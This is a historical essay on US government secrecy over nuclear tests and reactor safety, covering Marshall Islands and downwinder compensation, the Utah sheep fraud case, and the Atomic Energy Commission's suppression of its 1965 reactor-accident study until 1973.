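Compensation came much more slowly in the Marshall Islands than in Japan. Bravo's victims there received nothing until the mid-1960s, when the 82 people from Rongelap shared about $0.9 million, or roughly $11,000 each. In 1983 the United States and the Marshall Islands signed an agreement that led to the islands' independence. A related deal created a $150 million trust fund and a tribunal to award compensation for illnesses and injuries from the tests. By the early 2000s the tribunal could not pay its awards in full. The deal let the Marshallese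 ask for more money if circumstances changed, but the US Supreme Court rejected their petition in 2010.

The American embassy counts more than $604 million in total assistance to the affected atolls, including health care and resettlement. In 2024 Congress approved a new aid agreement that includes about $700 million for a trust fund that can help these communities. The United States still regards the earlier deal as a full settlement, however.

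The size of the remaining harm is uncertain. In 2010, researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout might account for about 170 cancers among Marshallese alive between 1948 and 1970, or 1.6 percent of all cancers in that group. For Rongelap, the estimate was 55 percent.

Secrecy probably weakened the islanders' bargaining position. The Energy Department declassified some records of the Pacific tests only in the 1990s, years after the settlement, and then reclassified some of them. But ignorance of the records does not explain the later shortfall in compensation, because by then a tribunal had awarded the Marshallese money that the United States declined to provide.

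### The American fallout dispute

After the AEC published its Bravo figures in February 1955, the argument in the United States turned to the small doses that test fallout was giving almost everyone. Strontium-90 was a particular worry because it behaves like calcium. It passes from grass to cows to milk and settles in children's bones, and half of it remains after about 29 years.

The AEC usually compared one person's dose with natural radiation or an X-ray, while its critics added up the risk over the whole population. If fallout gave each of the world's 2.9 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer, each person's risk would be small, but the expected toll would be 2,900 deaths. This calculation assumes that even a tiny dose carries some risk. If doses below a certain threshold cause no cancer, the toll could be zero. Nobody in the 1950s had enough data to know whether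 such a threshold existed.

Some of the dispute would therefore have happened even if the AEC had been fully open. But the AEC also handled critics badly. In 1955 it blocked the geneticist Hermann Muller, a Nobel laureate who had shown that X-rays cause mutations, from presenting a paper at a United Nations conference on atomic energy. The press found out, and the AEC had to admit its part.

In May and June 1957 a subcommittee of the Joint Committee, led by Representative Chet Holifield, held public hearings on fallout. Scientists from inside and outside the government testified, largely agreeing that any dose could damage genes but disagreeing about whether a low enough dose carried no risk of leukemia or bone cancer. Holifield strongly supported atomic energy, but he complained afterward that the AEC seemed to have a party line of playing down the danger. The hearings gave outsiders a large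 public record to work from. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling delivered to the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

In March 1959 Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, embarrassed the AEC again by releasing a Pentagon finding that debris came down from the stratosphere in about two years, much sooner than the AEC had been estimating. That left less time for strontium-90 to decay and spread out. In August President Eisenhower created the Federal Radiation Council to advise on radiation safety, which reduced the AEC's influence over the standards for judging its own tests. The AEC's loss of credibility contributed a good deal to this change, though the conflict between testing bombs and judging their safety would have existed even without it.

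The campaign for a test ban began soon after Bravo. In April 1954 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement". The American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any moratorium because they thought the Soviet Union would use it to catch up. The nuclear powers paused their tests in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed. In August 1963 those two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space.

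The National Security Archive traces the treaty partly to the outrage over Bravo. The terms support this, since the treaty banned the tests that spread the most fallout and still allowed underground ones. But it also exempted underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections to detect them. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also made both sides more willing to reach an agreement. Fallout itself was probably a stronger cause than secrecy about it, and pressure for a ban might even have come sooner if the AEC had been more candid.

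### The sheep case

The AEC tested bombs above ground in Nevada from 1951 to 1962. In the spring of 1953, two of the tests, Nancy and Harry, dropped fallout where 11,710 sheep were grazing. That spring and summer, 1,420 ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs died. The AEC announced in January 1954 that radioactivity was not responsible. The ranchers sued and lost in 1956, after most of the expert witnesses blamed cold, malnutrition and disease.

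Congressional hearings in 1979 revealed new documents, and the ranchers returned to the same judge. Christensen (1982), in *Bulloch v. United States*, concluded that government representatives had committed fraud on the court in the original trial. The most important evidence came from experiments at Hanford, where researchers had fed radioactive iodine to pregnant ewes. Of nine lambs born to one group, four were stillborn and the rest weighed about half as much as lambs in other groups. A veterinarian who investigated the Utah deaths in 1953 had described lambs that were mostly stillborn and about half the normal size. The AEC knew of the Hanford lambs, but the report it gave the ranchers mentioned the experiments only in references.

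Christensen also found that the AEC had pressed its own investigators to change their minds. Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian helping the government's lawyers, sent one investigator a "model letter" retracting the man's view that radiation had contributed to the deaths. The investigator signed it with minor changes. When the ranchers asked in writing whether anyone had disagreed with the AEC's report, the government replied that it knew of nobody who "now" disagreed, although another investigator had never abandoned his view that radiation might have contributed.

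The government had told the court that the sheep could not have received more than 5 roentgens. An AEC staff report supported this with readings of up to 4 thousandths of a roentgen an hour on the animals' backs, but omitted that they were taken 26 days after the exposure. If the decay rule for Bravo's fallout applies here, the highest reading implies about 9 roentgens an hour one hour after the explosion. An animal that stayed in fallout of this strength from the fifth hour onward would eventually have received about 33 roentgens. The rule is rough over several weeks, and wool is a poor place to measure, but the result fits the judge's finding that other information in the report indicated 30 to 100 roentgens or more.

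Christensen found no broad conspiracy and no motive of personal gain. Officials had wanted to protect the testing program from the courts and public opinion. They could do so because the AEC and its associates had a "virtual monopoly of knowledge" about fallout.

An appeals court reversed this decision by five votes to two. Seth (1985), writing for the majority in *Bulloch v. United States*, said that the ranchers had been able to obtain all the data and question the witnesses in 1956, and that they had chosen a losing strategy. The experts had also reported that the Utah ewes lacked the thyroid damage seen at Hanford. The two courts disagreed about whether the Hanford data were public in time. Seth said all of them were available in 1953, whereas Christensen found that the full report on the lambs did not appear until 1957.

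The two dissenting judges argued that a party that hides evidence commits fraud even if a more diligent opponent could have found it, and that the trial judge was better placed to decide whom to believe. The majority's best argument, about the thyroids, bears more on what killed the sheep than on whether officials were honest. The model letter, which Seth does not discuss, is hard to explain innocently. Still, the reversal means the finding of fraud has no legal force, and no court ever retried the cause of the deaths. The animals' deaths led to the first lawsuit, and the disclosures of 1979 led to the second.

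### The downwinders and the compensation act

Nearly 1,200 people also sued over some 500 human deaths and injuries. Helen Nisson, whose son died of leukemia, recalled in Andersen's *Atomic Test Case* that the government "kept saying that it wouldn't hurt us". In *Allen v. United States* (1984), Judge Bruce Jenkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah held the government liable in nine of the 24 test claims. He found for the government in 14 and left one open.

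The appeals court overturned those awards without deciding whether fallout had caused the cancers. American law protects the government from lawsuits over decisions that involve policy judgment, even negligent ones. Logan (1987), in *Allen v. United States*, held that this protection covered the AEC's choices about how closely to monitor fallout and what to tell the public. He wrote that the plaintiffs were "probably correct" that the government could have made better plans, but that this was not enough to make it liable. Judge Monroe McKay, in a separate opinion, listed some of the trial court's findings, including that officials had decided not to test milk for fear of alarming people. The lawsuit concerned secrecy as well as harm, because the plaintiffs argued that proper warnings would have let them avoid some of the radiation. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988.

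Congress offered another remedy in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990. A "downwinder" must show that he or she spent enough time in a listed area during the tests and later developed a listed disease. Claimants do not have to prove that radiation caused their illness, which would be nearly impossible because a cancer caused by fallout usually looks like any other and the AEC had measured few people's doses. Congress was compensating people for the harm itself, but the disclosures about the AEC had helped their cause. By the time Congress renewed the act, the government had approved 27,312 downwinder claims worth about $1.37 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Awards to Date* (2026).

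The act expired in 2024, and Congress revived it on 4 July 2025. The new version pays downwinders $100,000, covers all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico and parts of Arizona and Nevada, and adds people who lived near certain Manhattan Project waste. Claims are due by 31 December 2027. By 17 November 2026, people had filed more than 67,000 new claims, and the Justice Department (2026) had approved over 14,000 and awarded more than $1 billion.

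A bill introduced in August 2026 would raise the payment to $150,000, extend the deadline to 2042 and add Guam to the downwind areas, according to *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026). Under current law, those areas are all in American states, so the people of Rongelap cannot claim as downwinders.

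## Why did the Atomic Energy Commission withhold its 1965 reactor-accident study?

The officials who argued over the AEC's 1965 study of accidents at civilian power plants, which the agency kept quiet, worried about what opponents of nuclear power would do with the numbers. None of them seems to have claimed that publishing it would endanger national security. By contrast, some of what the AEC kept quiet about fallout could have helped a foreign weapons designer. Walker describes the dispute in detail, using the agency's minutes, memos and letters.

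### The 1957 study

The study began with a problem about insurance. Companies were reluctant to build reactors if a single accident could ruin them. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover, more than they had ever offered against any hazard, but a severe accident could cost far more. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy drafted a law for the government to add $500 million. James Ramey, then the committee's staff director, had suggested this rather arbitrary sum as a compromise. The AEC and the industry wanted unlimited cover, while some members of Congress did not want to give reactor owners a "blank check".

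Before acting on the bill, the committee asked the AEC how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. The AEC assigned the study to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which finished it in March 1957. The AEC's report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, became better known by its official label, WASH-740.

Brookhaven's scientists considered three accidents at a hypothetical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, enough to generate 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. In the worst one, the reactor suddenly lost its cooling water, and both the emergency cooling system and the containment building failed, according to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). Half of the fission products then escaped in very unfavorable weather. The reactor stood 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to Nuclear Monitor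 (2007), a newsletter critical of nuclear power. On these assumptions, the accident could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage.

The scientists were much less sure how likely this was. They called the probability "exceedingly low" but said reactors had not run long enough to provide a "dependable statistical basis" for a number. Their best guess, based on asking experts, was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per year for each reactor. At those rates, a country with 100 reactors could expect a catastrophe about once every 1,000 to 10 million years.

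The AEC published Brookhaven's 1957 accident study, but its frightening estimates had little effect on Congress, which passed the Price-Anderson Act that year after hardly any debate. Private and government coverage together came to $560 million, or 8 percent of the damage in the study's worst case. Victims of a costlier accident would have to ask Congress for the rest.

### A casual request for an update

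The Price-Anderson Act applied to reactors licensed before 1 August 1967. In 1963 a New Jersey utility, Jersey Central Power and Light, was about to order a large reactor called Oyster Creek and did not expect to finish it until 1968. It asked the AEC whether the Act would cover the reactor if its construction permit was issued before the deadline. The AEC thought so, but proposed a short amendment to remove any doubt.

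The coal industry used the amendment to attack nuclear power. In 1959 coal producers, railroads, the mine workers' union and others had formed the National Coal Policy Conference, which campaigned against federal favors for nuclear power. In March 1964 Representative John Saylor, from a coal-mining part of Pennsylvania, introduced a rival amendment that would have denied coverage to any plant without an operating license by the deadline. He argued that taxpayers had no reason to insure reactors if they were as safe as the AEC and the nuclear industry claimed.

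At a hearing on the AEC's amendment, Representative Chet Holifield asked Ramey, who had since become an AEC commissioner, whether the agency would update the Brookhaven study before it sought to extend the law. Walker describes the question as quite casual, but Holifield had opposed the original act and still had some doubts about it, so he may have wanted to know the answer. Ramey answered, "Yes, sir," which committed the AEC to a new study. The amendment soon passed.

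### What Brookhaven assumed

Brookhaven took on the work in July 1964 and hoped to finish in three months. Kenneth Downes, a mechanical engineer who had directed the 1957 study, led a team of ten scientists. Clifford Beck, a physicist and the AEC's deputy director of regulation, chaired a steering committee of about ten. At its first meeting, on 5 August, the committee agreed that the report should be as objective as possible. It wanted to avoid both "over-pessimism", which could make the public reject nuclear energy, and "under-pessimism", which could look like a whitewash.

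Some members expected better results than in 1957 because engineers had since learned a good deal about reactors and designed better safety systems and containment buildings. But reactors had also grown. Oyster Creek would generate 515 megawatts of electricity, several times as much as the plant in the first study. Brookhaven's new model was a reactor generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity, which would produce roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, six times as much as the 1957 model, and make fission products six times as fast.

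The Brookhaven team largely settled the outcome by declining to estimate the probability of an accident, for which it had neither the expertise nor the data, and by not assuming that the new safety systems would work. Downes reminded the steering committee that the assignment was to describe the worst imaginable accident, which he defined as the most pessimistic one "that cannot be shown false". In the scenario he presented in December, the fuel melted and fell to the bottom of the reactor vessel, every safety system failed, and the containment building had a large hole in it. Radioactivity could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

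Most of the figures below come from Walker. The update's injury figure comes from the Environment & Society Portal's short reference article *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, which mistakenly treats the update as a report issued in 1965.

| Worst case | 1957 study | 1965 update |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical output of the reactor | 100 to 200 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| Deaths | 3,400 | 45,000 |
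| Injuries | 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |
| Contaminated area | 150,000 square miles | 4,000 to 39,000 square miles |

These numbers are rough, and they do not all fit together. Brookhaven's scientists told the steering committee in December that the worst consequences would be 40 to 100 times the 1957 estimates, but deaths in the table rose only about 13-fold and property damage about 2.4-fold. Walker does not explain the discrepancy. If Nuclear Monitor is right about the 1957 figure, the contaminated area even appears to have shrunk, perhaps because the two studies used different thresholds for contamination. The figure of 45,000 deaths was one of several early estimates. Brookhaven soon decided to leave deaths and injuries out of the report because the estimates were so uncertain and would provoke a highly emotional reaction.

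AEC officials told Downes that a study with no probabilities and no credit for safety systems was not worth doing. They had a point, since a plant's containment building exists to hold in whatever escapes from the reactor. William Cottrell, who coordinated nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, complained that Brookhaven had ignored Oak Ridge experiments measuring how much radioactive material escapes from damaged fuel. He thought using these results would significantly reduce the estimated damage.

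Downes replied that the improvements were unproven, too small to matter, or liable to fail. He also knew of no experiment that substantially changed the worst case. This was a reasonable answer to the question Congress had asked, because the government's insurance would matter most if the safety systems did not work.

David Okrent sat on the steering committee for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that reviewed reactor designs for the AEC. He complained that his colleagues seemed secretly to hope that some other group would supply optimistic probabilities. Beck agreed that the committee could not ignore the results just because they were unpleasant.

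### The AEC's dilemma

The AEC's Division of Reactor Development, whose job was to encourage civilian nuclear power, was especially alarmed. Stanley Szawlewicz, a branch chief there, warned in November that opponents of new reactors, including the coal lobby, would quote the worst case and ignore any statement about how unlikely it was. He proposed studying "reasonable accidents that are still considered incredible by most standards" instead. The steering committee never seriously considered this, perhaps because the idea was contradictory.

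If Brookhaven had instead assumed that the containment building worked, its study would have shown very little radioactivity leaving the plant. The damage to the public would then have been so small that Congress might have asked, as Saylor already was, why the industry needed government insurance at all. The AEC therefore needed the study to describe an accident severe enough to justify the Price-Anderson Act but not so severe that people would refuse to live near a reactor.

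These two positions are compatible, because a very unlikely accident can still be too expensive for any private insurer to cover. But to persuade the public of this, the AEC needed a credible estimate of the accident's probability, and it did not have one.

As a way out, Beck suggested on 16 December that Brookhaven write two reports. The first, of 15 to 20 pages, would state in general terms that the consequences could be worse than in 1957, without saying how much worse, which would be enough to support extending the law. The second would contain the data and calculations and would appear several months later, with no mention of insurance. Beck denied wanting to hide anything, since the public would eventually get both. But the detailed numbers would have come out only after Congress had received the summary, and possibly after it had voted. Some of those present seemed uneasy, but they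 agreed to try it.

### The limit of one in 500

Beck had meanwhile hired the Planning Research Corporation to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The firm examined the record of various types of American reactors, which had run for a combined 1,500 years. It concluded with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 for each year a reactor ran.

A short calculation gives the same figure. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is p in every reactor-year, and that what happens in one reactor-year does not affect the others. The chance of getting through one reactor-year safely is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through 1,500 of them is (1 − p)^1500. If p is large, such a long run without a catastrophe would be very surprising. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that gives the run less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value that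 survives is the solution of:

(1 − p)^1500 = 0.05

Taking the 1,500th root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.998, so p is 0.002, or one in 500.

This is an upper limit, and the true probability could be much lower. If the true chance were one in 10,000, reactors would have had an 86 percent chance of reaching 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe, compared with 99.85 percent if it were one in a million. The safe record fits both values well, so it cannot distinguish between them. The limit was as high as one in 500 mainly because few reactors had run, and only for a few years.

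More experience would have lowered the limit only slowly. For a record with no catastrophes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of reactor-years. Confirming even the most pessimistic guess from 1957, one in 100,000, would take about 300,000 reactor-years without a catastrophe, or 100 reactors running for 3,000 years. The calculation is also valid only if all reactors are equally safe, which was doubtful when the industry was moving to much larger ones.

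The firm's analysts believed the true probability was lower than their limit. They said that if it were one in 500, there would be "serious reservations about the safety of nuclear reactors". Wellock explains that the number reassured nobody because, with 1,000 reactors, a rate of one in 500 would mean two major accidents every year.

A second estimate, based on expert judgment and data on equipment failures, went to the opposite extreme and put the probability of an accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. Wellock notes that even at the highest of these probabilities, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had only one accident. The AEC's regulatory staff considered these estimates useless.

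Multiplying Brookhaven's $17 billion damage estimate by the accident probabilities shows how large the uncertainty was. At one in 500, the average damage would be $34 million per reactor per year. At one in a billion, the lowest probability Beck cited in his draft, it would be $17. That range was too wide for an insurer to set a price or for a town to decide whether to accept a reactor.

Beck's January 1965 draft was fairly frank about all this. He argued that better knowledge and equipment had made a catastrophe much less likely since 1957, but admitted that he could not reliably estimate the probability. He also reported hundreds of minor incidents over the previous seven years. Some involved cracked or corroded parts, including pipes, valves and even pressure vessels, and might have become serious accidents.

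### From two reports to a two-page letter

Brookhaven finished its draft on the consequences in the same month, but the draft contained no damage figures. The scientists wrote that they had found no reason to expect less damage than the 1957 study had estimated, and that "conceivably the damages could be substantially greater". Walker calls this so understated that it was misleading, because the same scientists had already calculated the $17 billion damage figure and planned to publish it separately.

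Beck then showed both drafts to a reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's main association. AEC and Brookhaven officials hoped that the industry's experts would know of something that made the results less severe. The committee's chairman, Harold Vann, asked whether the findings meant that companies should stop building reactors. Downes said no, but added that the findings showed that "complete reliance must be placed on engineered safeguards".

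The industry did not want the study published. Vann's committee suggested reducing it to a few phrases saying the effects would be "considerably worse" than the 1957 study had estimated if every safety system failed. Beck replied that too many people already knew how detailed the work was. In February Vann proposed that the AEC send the drafts to other experts for review and give the Joint Committee a short statement saying the update was incomplete. He questioned the value of a report whose assumptions were so far "from reality as to make the analytical results meaningless". That month many delegates at a meeting of the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, wanted the AEC to abandon the update. They complained that people quoted the 1957 study out of context more often than in context.

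The five commissioners learned of the problem only on 17 March 1965, when Beck briefed them. They did not want to release the worst-case figures, which they feared would seriously slow the growth of nuclear power. But they also needed the Price-Anderson Act, and they knew that people outside the agency had heard about the drafts. They leaned toward Vann's idea of a short letter. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, did not mention the study in his diary that day and described the commissioners' meeting as a debate over a contract at Hanford (Seaborg (1989), in *Journal of Glenn T. Seaborg*).

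The diary shows much more concern about coal. On 12 March the commissioners had discussed how to respond to an "onslaught on nuclear power" that the National Coal Association was preparing. On 20 March Seaborg had lunch with the association's president and two colleagues. Two days later he told Holifield that they were frightened of nuclear power's growth and were considering a national campaign to attack its safety and oppose the Price-Anderson Act. Seaborg had tried to talk them out of it and thought he had at least won a delay.

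That spring the two sides reached an unwritten agreement. The AEC would stop criticizing coal plants for polluting the air, and the coal industry would stop attacking nuclear power on safety. Walker finds it unclear whether the AEC made this deal with the Brookhaven study in mind. The dates suggest the study was not the original reason, since the commissioners were discussing the coal campaign five days before Beck briefed them. Still, the deal made it easier to withhold the study, because the AEC had feared questions from the coal lobby more than from anyone else. It also kept criticism of two dangerous technologies from the public.

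One commissioner, John Palfrey, had second thoughts and objected to withholding the study. Palfrey, a law professor who had helped to lead an influential 1956 study of nuclear insurance, wrote to his colleagues on 25 March, three days after the AEC's staff had briefed them on whether to allow reactors inside cities. He pointed out that the AEC was treating the risk as small enough to impose on city dwellers while telling Congress that it was too large for reactor companies to bear. He warned that "we will look still worse" if the AEC also avoided publishing the Brookhaven work.

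In April the commissioners were considering two options. The "Short Form" would consist of a letter from Brookhaven summarizing its findings in general terms and a letter from the AEC to the Joint Committee. The "Long Form" would include the full drafts on probability and consequences. Neither option included Brookhaven's damage figures, which had caused the trouble.

The commissioners eventually chose a two-page letter, shorter than either. Seaborg discussed it with Holifield, the congressman who had asked for the study, showed him a draft and got his approval. On 18 June Seaborg sent the letter to the Joint Committee. It said that a major accident was even less likely than in 1957 but that the consequences could be "substantially more". He argued that both points strengthened the case for extending the law. Walker considers the letter an accurate but delicate summary, deliberately written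 to hide how much work lay behind it. He does not record whether Seaborg told Holifield the figures.

Ramey and Palfrey testified in favor of a ten-year extension four days later. The coal industry representatives kept to their agreement and mentioned the Brookhaven update only once, in passing. They complained that the law was a subsidy and that it left victims with nobody to sue once the $560 million ran out. The Joint Committee unanimously recommended the extension in August, and Congress soon passed it by a large majority.

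The new law kept the limit at $560 million. According to *Nuclear Energy*, an account of the insurance pools, private insurers raised their share by $14 million, to $74 million, from January 1966, and the government's share fell by the same amount. The limit was 8 percent of the worst-case damage in the published study but only about 3 percent of the $17 billion in the unpublished one. The unpublished figure was directly relevant to the coal lobby's complaint that the law protected victims too little, though Congress might well have kept the same limit if it had known.

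### *Nucleonics* and David Pesonen

The AEC did not classify the study. Wellock describes it as unreleased but "not secret". Palfrey had mentioned it in a speech to the Atomic Industrial Forum in December 1964, and Beck had given drafts to people from the industry. No law stopped the AEC from publishing the study, though the Freedom of Information Act was still a year away.

The AEC had to rely on persuasion and careful wording to keep the study quiet. In June 1965 Ramey learned that reporters from *Nucleonics*, a trade journal, had got Brookhaven scientists to admit that it existed. He telephoned the editors and persuaded them not to publish anything about it. The commissioners also agreed to tell industry groups waiting for the study that there would be no final report.

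Beck wrote to the steering committee on 23 June that the outcome had taken "a long series of complicated maneuvers and negotiations". He said that the update had not been completed, which was technically true because the AEC had decided not to complete it.

In August David Pesonen, who had led a successful campaign against a reactor planned for Bodega Bay, on the California coast, wrote to Palfrey. He had read Palfrey's December speech and asked for a copy of the new study. Palfrey sent him Seaborg's letter of 18 June. Pesonen replied in September that the letter did not really answer his request and made the update sound finished. On 8 October Palfrey wrote back that the AEC had reviewed the earlier study but that "no new report is in existence or contemplated".

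Palfrey could have defended his answer only by arguing that a draft is not a report. The AEC had a draft on probability, a draft on consequences and a set of damage estimates. Palfrey knew about the drafts, since he had urged his colleagues to publish the work. Anyone reading his answer would have concluded that there was nothing to request. He and Beck had both wanted more openness, but once the decision went against them, they helped conceal the study.

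Pesonen did not believe Palfrey. On 18 October he published an article in *The Nation*, a left-leaning magazine, saying that the AEC appeared to have "abandoned or suppressed" a major research project for public relations reasons and to get the insurance law extended. He reviewed the 1957 figures and emphasized the industry's objections to publishing new ones. He was essentially right, although he did not have the new figures. When others asked about the article, the AEC repeated what Palfrey had told Pesonen. The agency did not release the documents until 1973.

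### What the AEC lost and what the public lost

Walker thinks science lost little when the study was withheld. Brookhaven used better computer models of how fission products escape and spread, but made no major advance in method. Its main finding was the obvious one that if every safety system fails, an accident is worse at a large reactor than at a small one. Walker still calls the decision to withhold the study "inept as well as ill-advised".

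The study's assumptions support the first judgment. Brookhaven assumed, without showing, that a melted core would disable the safety systems and open a large hole in the containment building, and then calculated what would follow. Nobody could learn from the result how likely these failures were or which improvement would do most to prevent them. A physicist with the 1957 report and a list of new reactors could have worked out without the study that the worst possible accident had become more severe.

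One of the assumptions soon looked less far-fetched. In 1966, Wellock writes, reviewers of two large new reactors realized that a melted core might have enough energy to get through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, later said that after this, nuclear experts could no longer call the damage described in WASH-740 impossible and had to argue that it was very improbable. Downes had been right that nobody could prove his worst case false, although Brookhaven had not discovered this problem.

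It is hard to say whether publication would have led anyone to the problem sooner. The experts best placed to notice it already knew about the study. Okrent, for example, had sat on its steering committee and was still on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in 1966. Walker's first judgment therefore seems right about specialists inside the system, who lost very little when the AEC kept the study from the public because they already had access to it.

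Other people lost more from the secrecy. Beck's draft described cracks and corrosion that could have caused serious accidents, and an operating record too short to rule out an accident rate as high as one in 500. These facts did not depend on Brookhaven's extreme assumptions, and they would have been useful to a city considering a reactor and to members of Congress deciding how much insurance was enough. The "Long Form" would have included both. The worst-case death toll was probably the least informative part of what the AEC withheld, but fear of such numbers kept the rest from the public too.

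Walker's second judgment is easier to accept. The AEC was trying to hide something that one of its own commissioners had announced in a speech. Scientists at Brookhaven and Oak Ridge, a committee of industry executives and the trade press also knew about it. Pesonen worked out the main facts within four months of Seaborg's letter. The secrecy gave critics a new complaint, and if the numbers became public, the AEC would have to explain both them and its denials.

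The AEC had reason to expect that opponents would use the figures to frighten people, but Walker's view that suppressing them was "probably inevitable" seems too strong. The AEC had published the 1957 figures and still got the law it wanted, and opponents of several planned reactors had rarely mentioned those figures since. Publishing was riskier by 1965, when the coal industry had organized and local groups had begun to defeat reactor projects. But Palfrey's alternative was available, and he had explained clearly why the AEC should take it. Walker's own explanation is that a short letter was the only course everyone in the agency could accept, and that the AEC's commitment to developing nuclear power "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program".

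## How did the reactor study become public, and what did the agency do next?

The AEC kept its 1965 accident study from the public until 1973, when a lawyer's threat to sue persuaded its leaders to release the papers. By then the agency had started a much larger study, which some officials hoped would make people forget the old figures. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, mostly for other reasons.

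### From refusal to release

Opponents of nuclear power asked for the update, and the AEC refused, according to Wellock. Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, was harder to ignore. When he asked for the update, the AEC turned him down as well, but promised "an entirely new revision" of WASH-740, the 1957 study. In early 1971 it gave the main part of this job to its regulatory staff, with a few people and a budget of about $200,000. They also had dozens of license applications to process, and made no progress on the revision.

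Meanwhile, the law had changed to make government records easier to get. When David Pesonen asked for the update in 1965, an agency could keep records confidential for "good cause" and turn away anyone without a direct interest in them. The Freedom of Information Act, which took effect in July 1967, let anyone request a federal record without giving a reason. An agency that refused had to show that the record fell under one of nine exemptions, and a judge could order the agency to release it.

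The update was unclassified, so the AEC could not have used the exemption for classified information and would have had to rely mainly on the one for drafts and internal memos. In January 1973 the Supreme Court limited that exemption in *EPA v. Mink*, a case about government papers on an underground nuclear test in Alaska. The justices said that agencies could generally protect the advice and opinions in internal papers, but not purely factual material. The AEC could have argued that Brookhaven's damage estimates were opinions, but it would have had more trouble making that argument about a list of cracked pipes and corroded valves.

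The same decision made classification a much stronger defense. The justices held that a judge could not examine the classified test papers to decide whether they should be secret. If the AEC had found a way to classify the update in 1965, Cherry's threat would probably have failed. In November 1974, Congress overrode President Ford's veto and allowed judges to inspect classified documents.

A lawsuit took time even with a good case. In October 1972 a conservation group in Indiana sued the AEC under the act for records about its work. The judge issued his decision 22 months later (Sharp, 1974, *Porter County Chap., Etc. v. United States Atom. En. Com'n*).

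Accounts differ on who forced the AEC to release the update. Wellock credits Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, who threatened to sue for it, apparently in the spring of 1973. The AEC's leaders decided they had no choice. Nuclear Monitor credits the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with forcing publication through a Freedom of Information request.

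Both accounts could be true. The act allowed a lawsuit only after an agency had failed to provide a requested record, so Cherry's threat depended on someone having made a request. Cherry and the Union were also allies, since he represented a coalition that relied on the Union's experts at the AEC's hearings on emergency cooling. Ford's *The cult of the atom* drew on hundreds of requests that he and his colleagues at the Union had made, so they plausibly asked for the update too. But Wellock's account of why the AEC gave in is more reliable, because he is the historian of the agency that inherited the AEC's regulatory files, while Nuclear Monitor mentions the request in one sentence of an article written 34 years later.

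The AEC released the papers in 1973, apparently before September. The papers seem to have formed a large numbered file, since there was no finished report to publish. In 1980 the journalist Grossman asked for a page from "Document 136" of the update, an April 1965 letter from a scientist at the Battelle Memorial Institute to the AEC's Stanley Szawlewicz (Grossman, 1980).

Releasing the file was probably worse for the AEC than publishing a report in 1965 would have been. A report would have given critics alarming figures along with the AEC's explanation of them. The file also let them read officials' letters, including some from the months when the AEC was deciding what to hide.

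### Why the AEC wanted a new study

Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's last chairman, called WASH-740 an "albatross around our necks". The agency commissioned a new study partly out of embarrassment over the old figures, but it also had several reasons that came from environmental law.

The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in January 1970, required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The AEC left the worst reactor accidents, which it called Class 9, out of these assessments. It judged their probability to be about one in 100 million, too low to take seriously. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted the AEC to support this claim with more than its own judgment.

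The unpublished 1965 papers would have been useful in that argument. One in 100 million was the top of the range that the AEC's own staff had dismissed as useless, though the match may be a coincidence. Anyone who had also seen the limit of one in 500 could have asked how the AEC had become so certain.

In the summer of 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC was not complying with the environmental law. The case concerned the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland, but Buck writes that the changes it forced affected virtually every nuclear plant, operating or under review. The AEC now had to assess all environmental effects itself at each stage of licensing. The ruling was one of the AEC's worst defeats. The update played no part in it and stayed secret for another two years.

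Nixon also began appointing commissioners from outside the nuclear establishment. James Schlesinger, an economist, became chairman in August 1971, and Ray, a marine biologist, joined a year later. They were more open to new ways of judging safety than their predecessors.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also wanted a study, for its own reasons, because other congressional committees had started to challenge its control over nuclear matters and there were proposals to break up the AEC. Saul Levine, an AEC employee on loan to the committee, suggested that it ask for a report on the AEC's approach to safety and on the probability and consequences of major accidents. This was largely what the AEC had already promised Gravel. In 1965 the committee had accepted a two-page letter in place of a study, but in late 1971 its staff pressed the AEC to start one.

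Since 1965, engineers had also developed a better method based on the fault tree, which Bell Labs devised in 1962 for a missile program. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a large failure back to the smaller failures that could combine to cause it. Suppose that a cooling system fails only if both of its pumps fail, and that each pump has a one-in-100 chance of failing when needed. The system then has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, provided that nothing can disable both pumps at once. Analysts could use fault trees to estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened, which they could not do from the operating record alone. They still had to think of every way things could go wrong.

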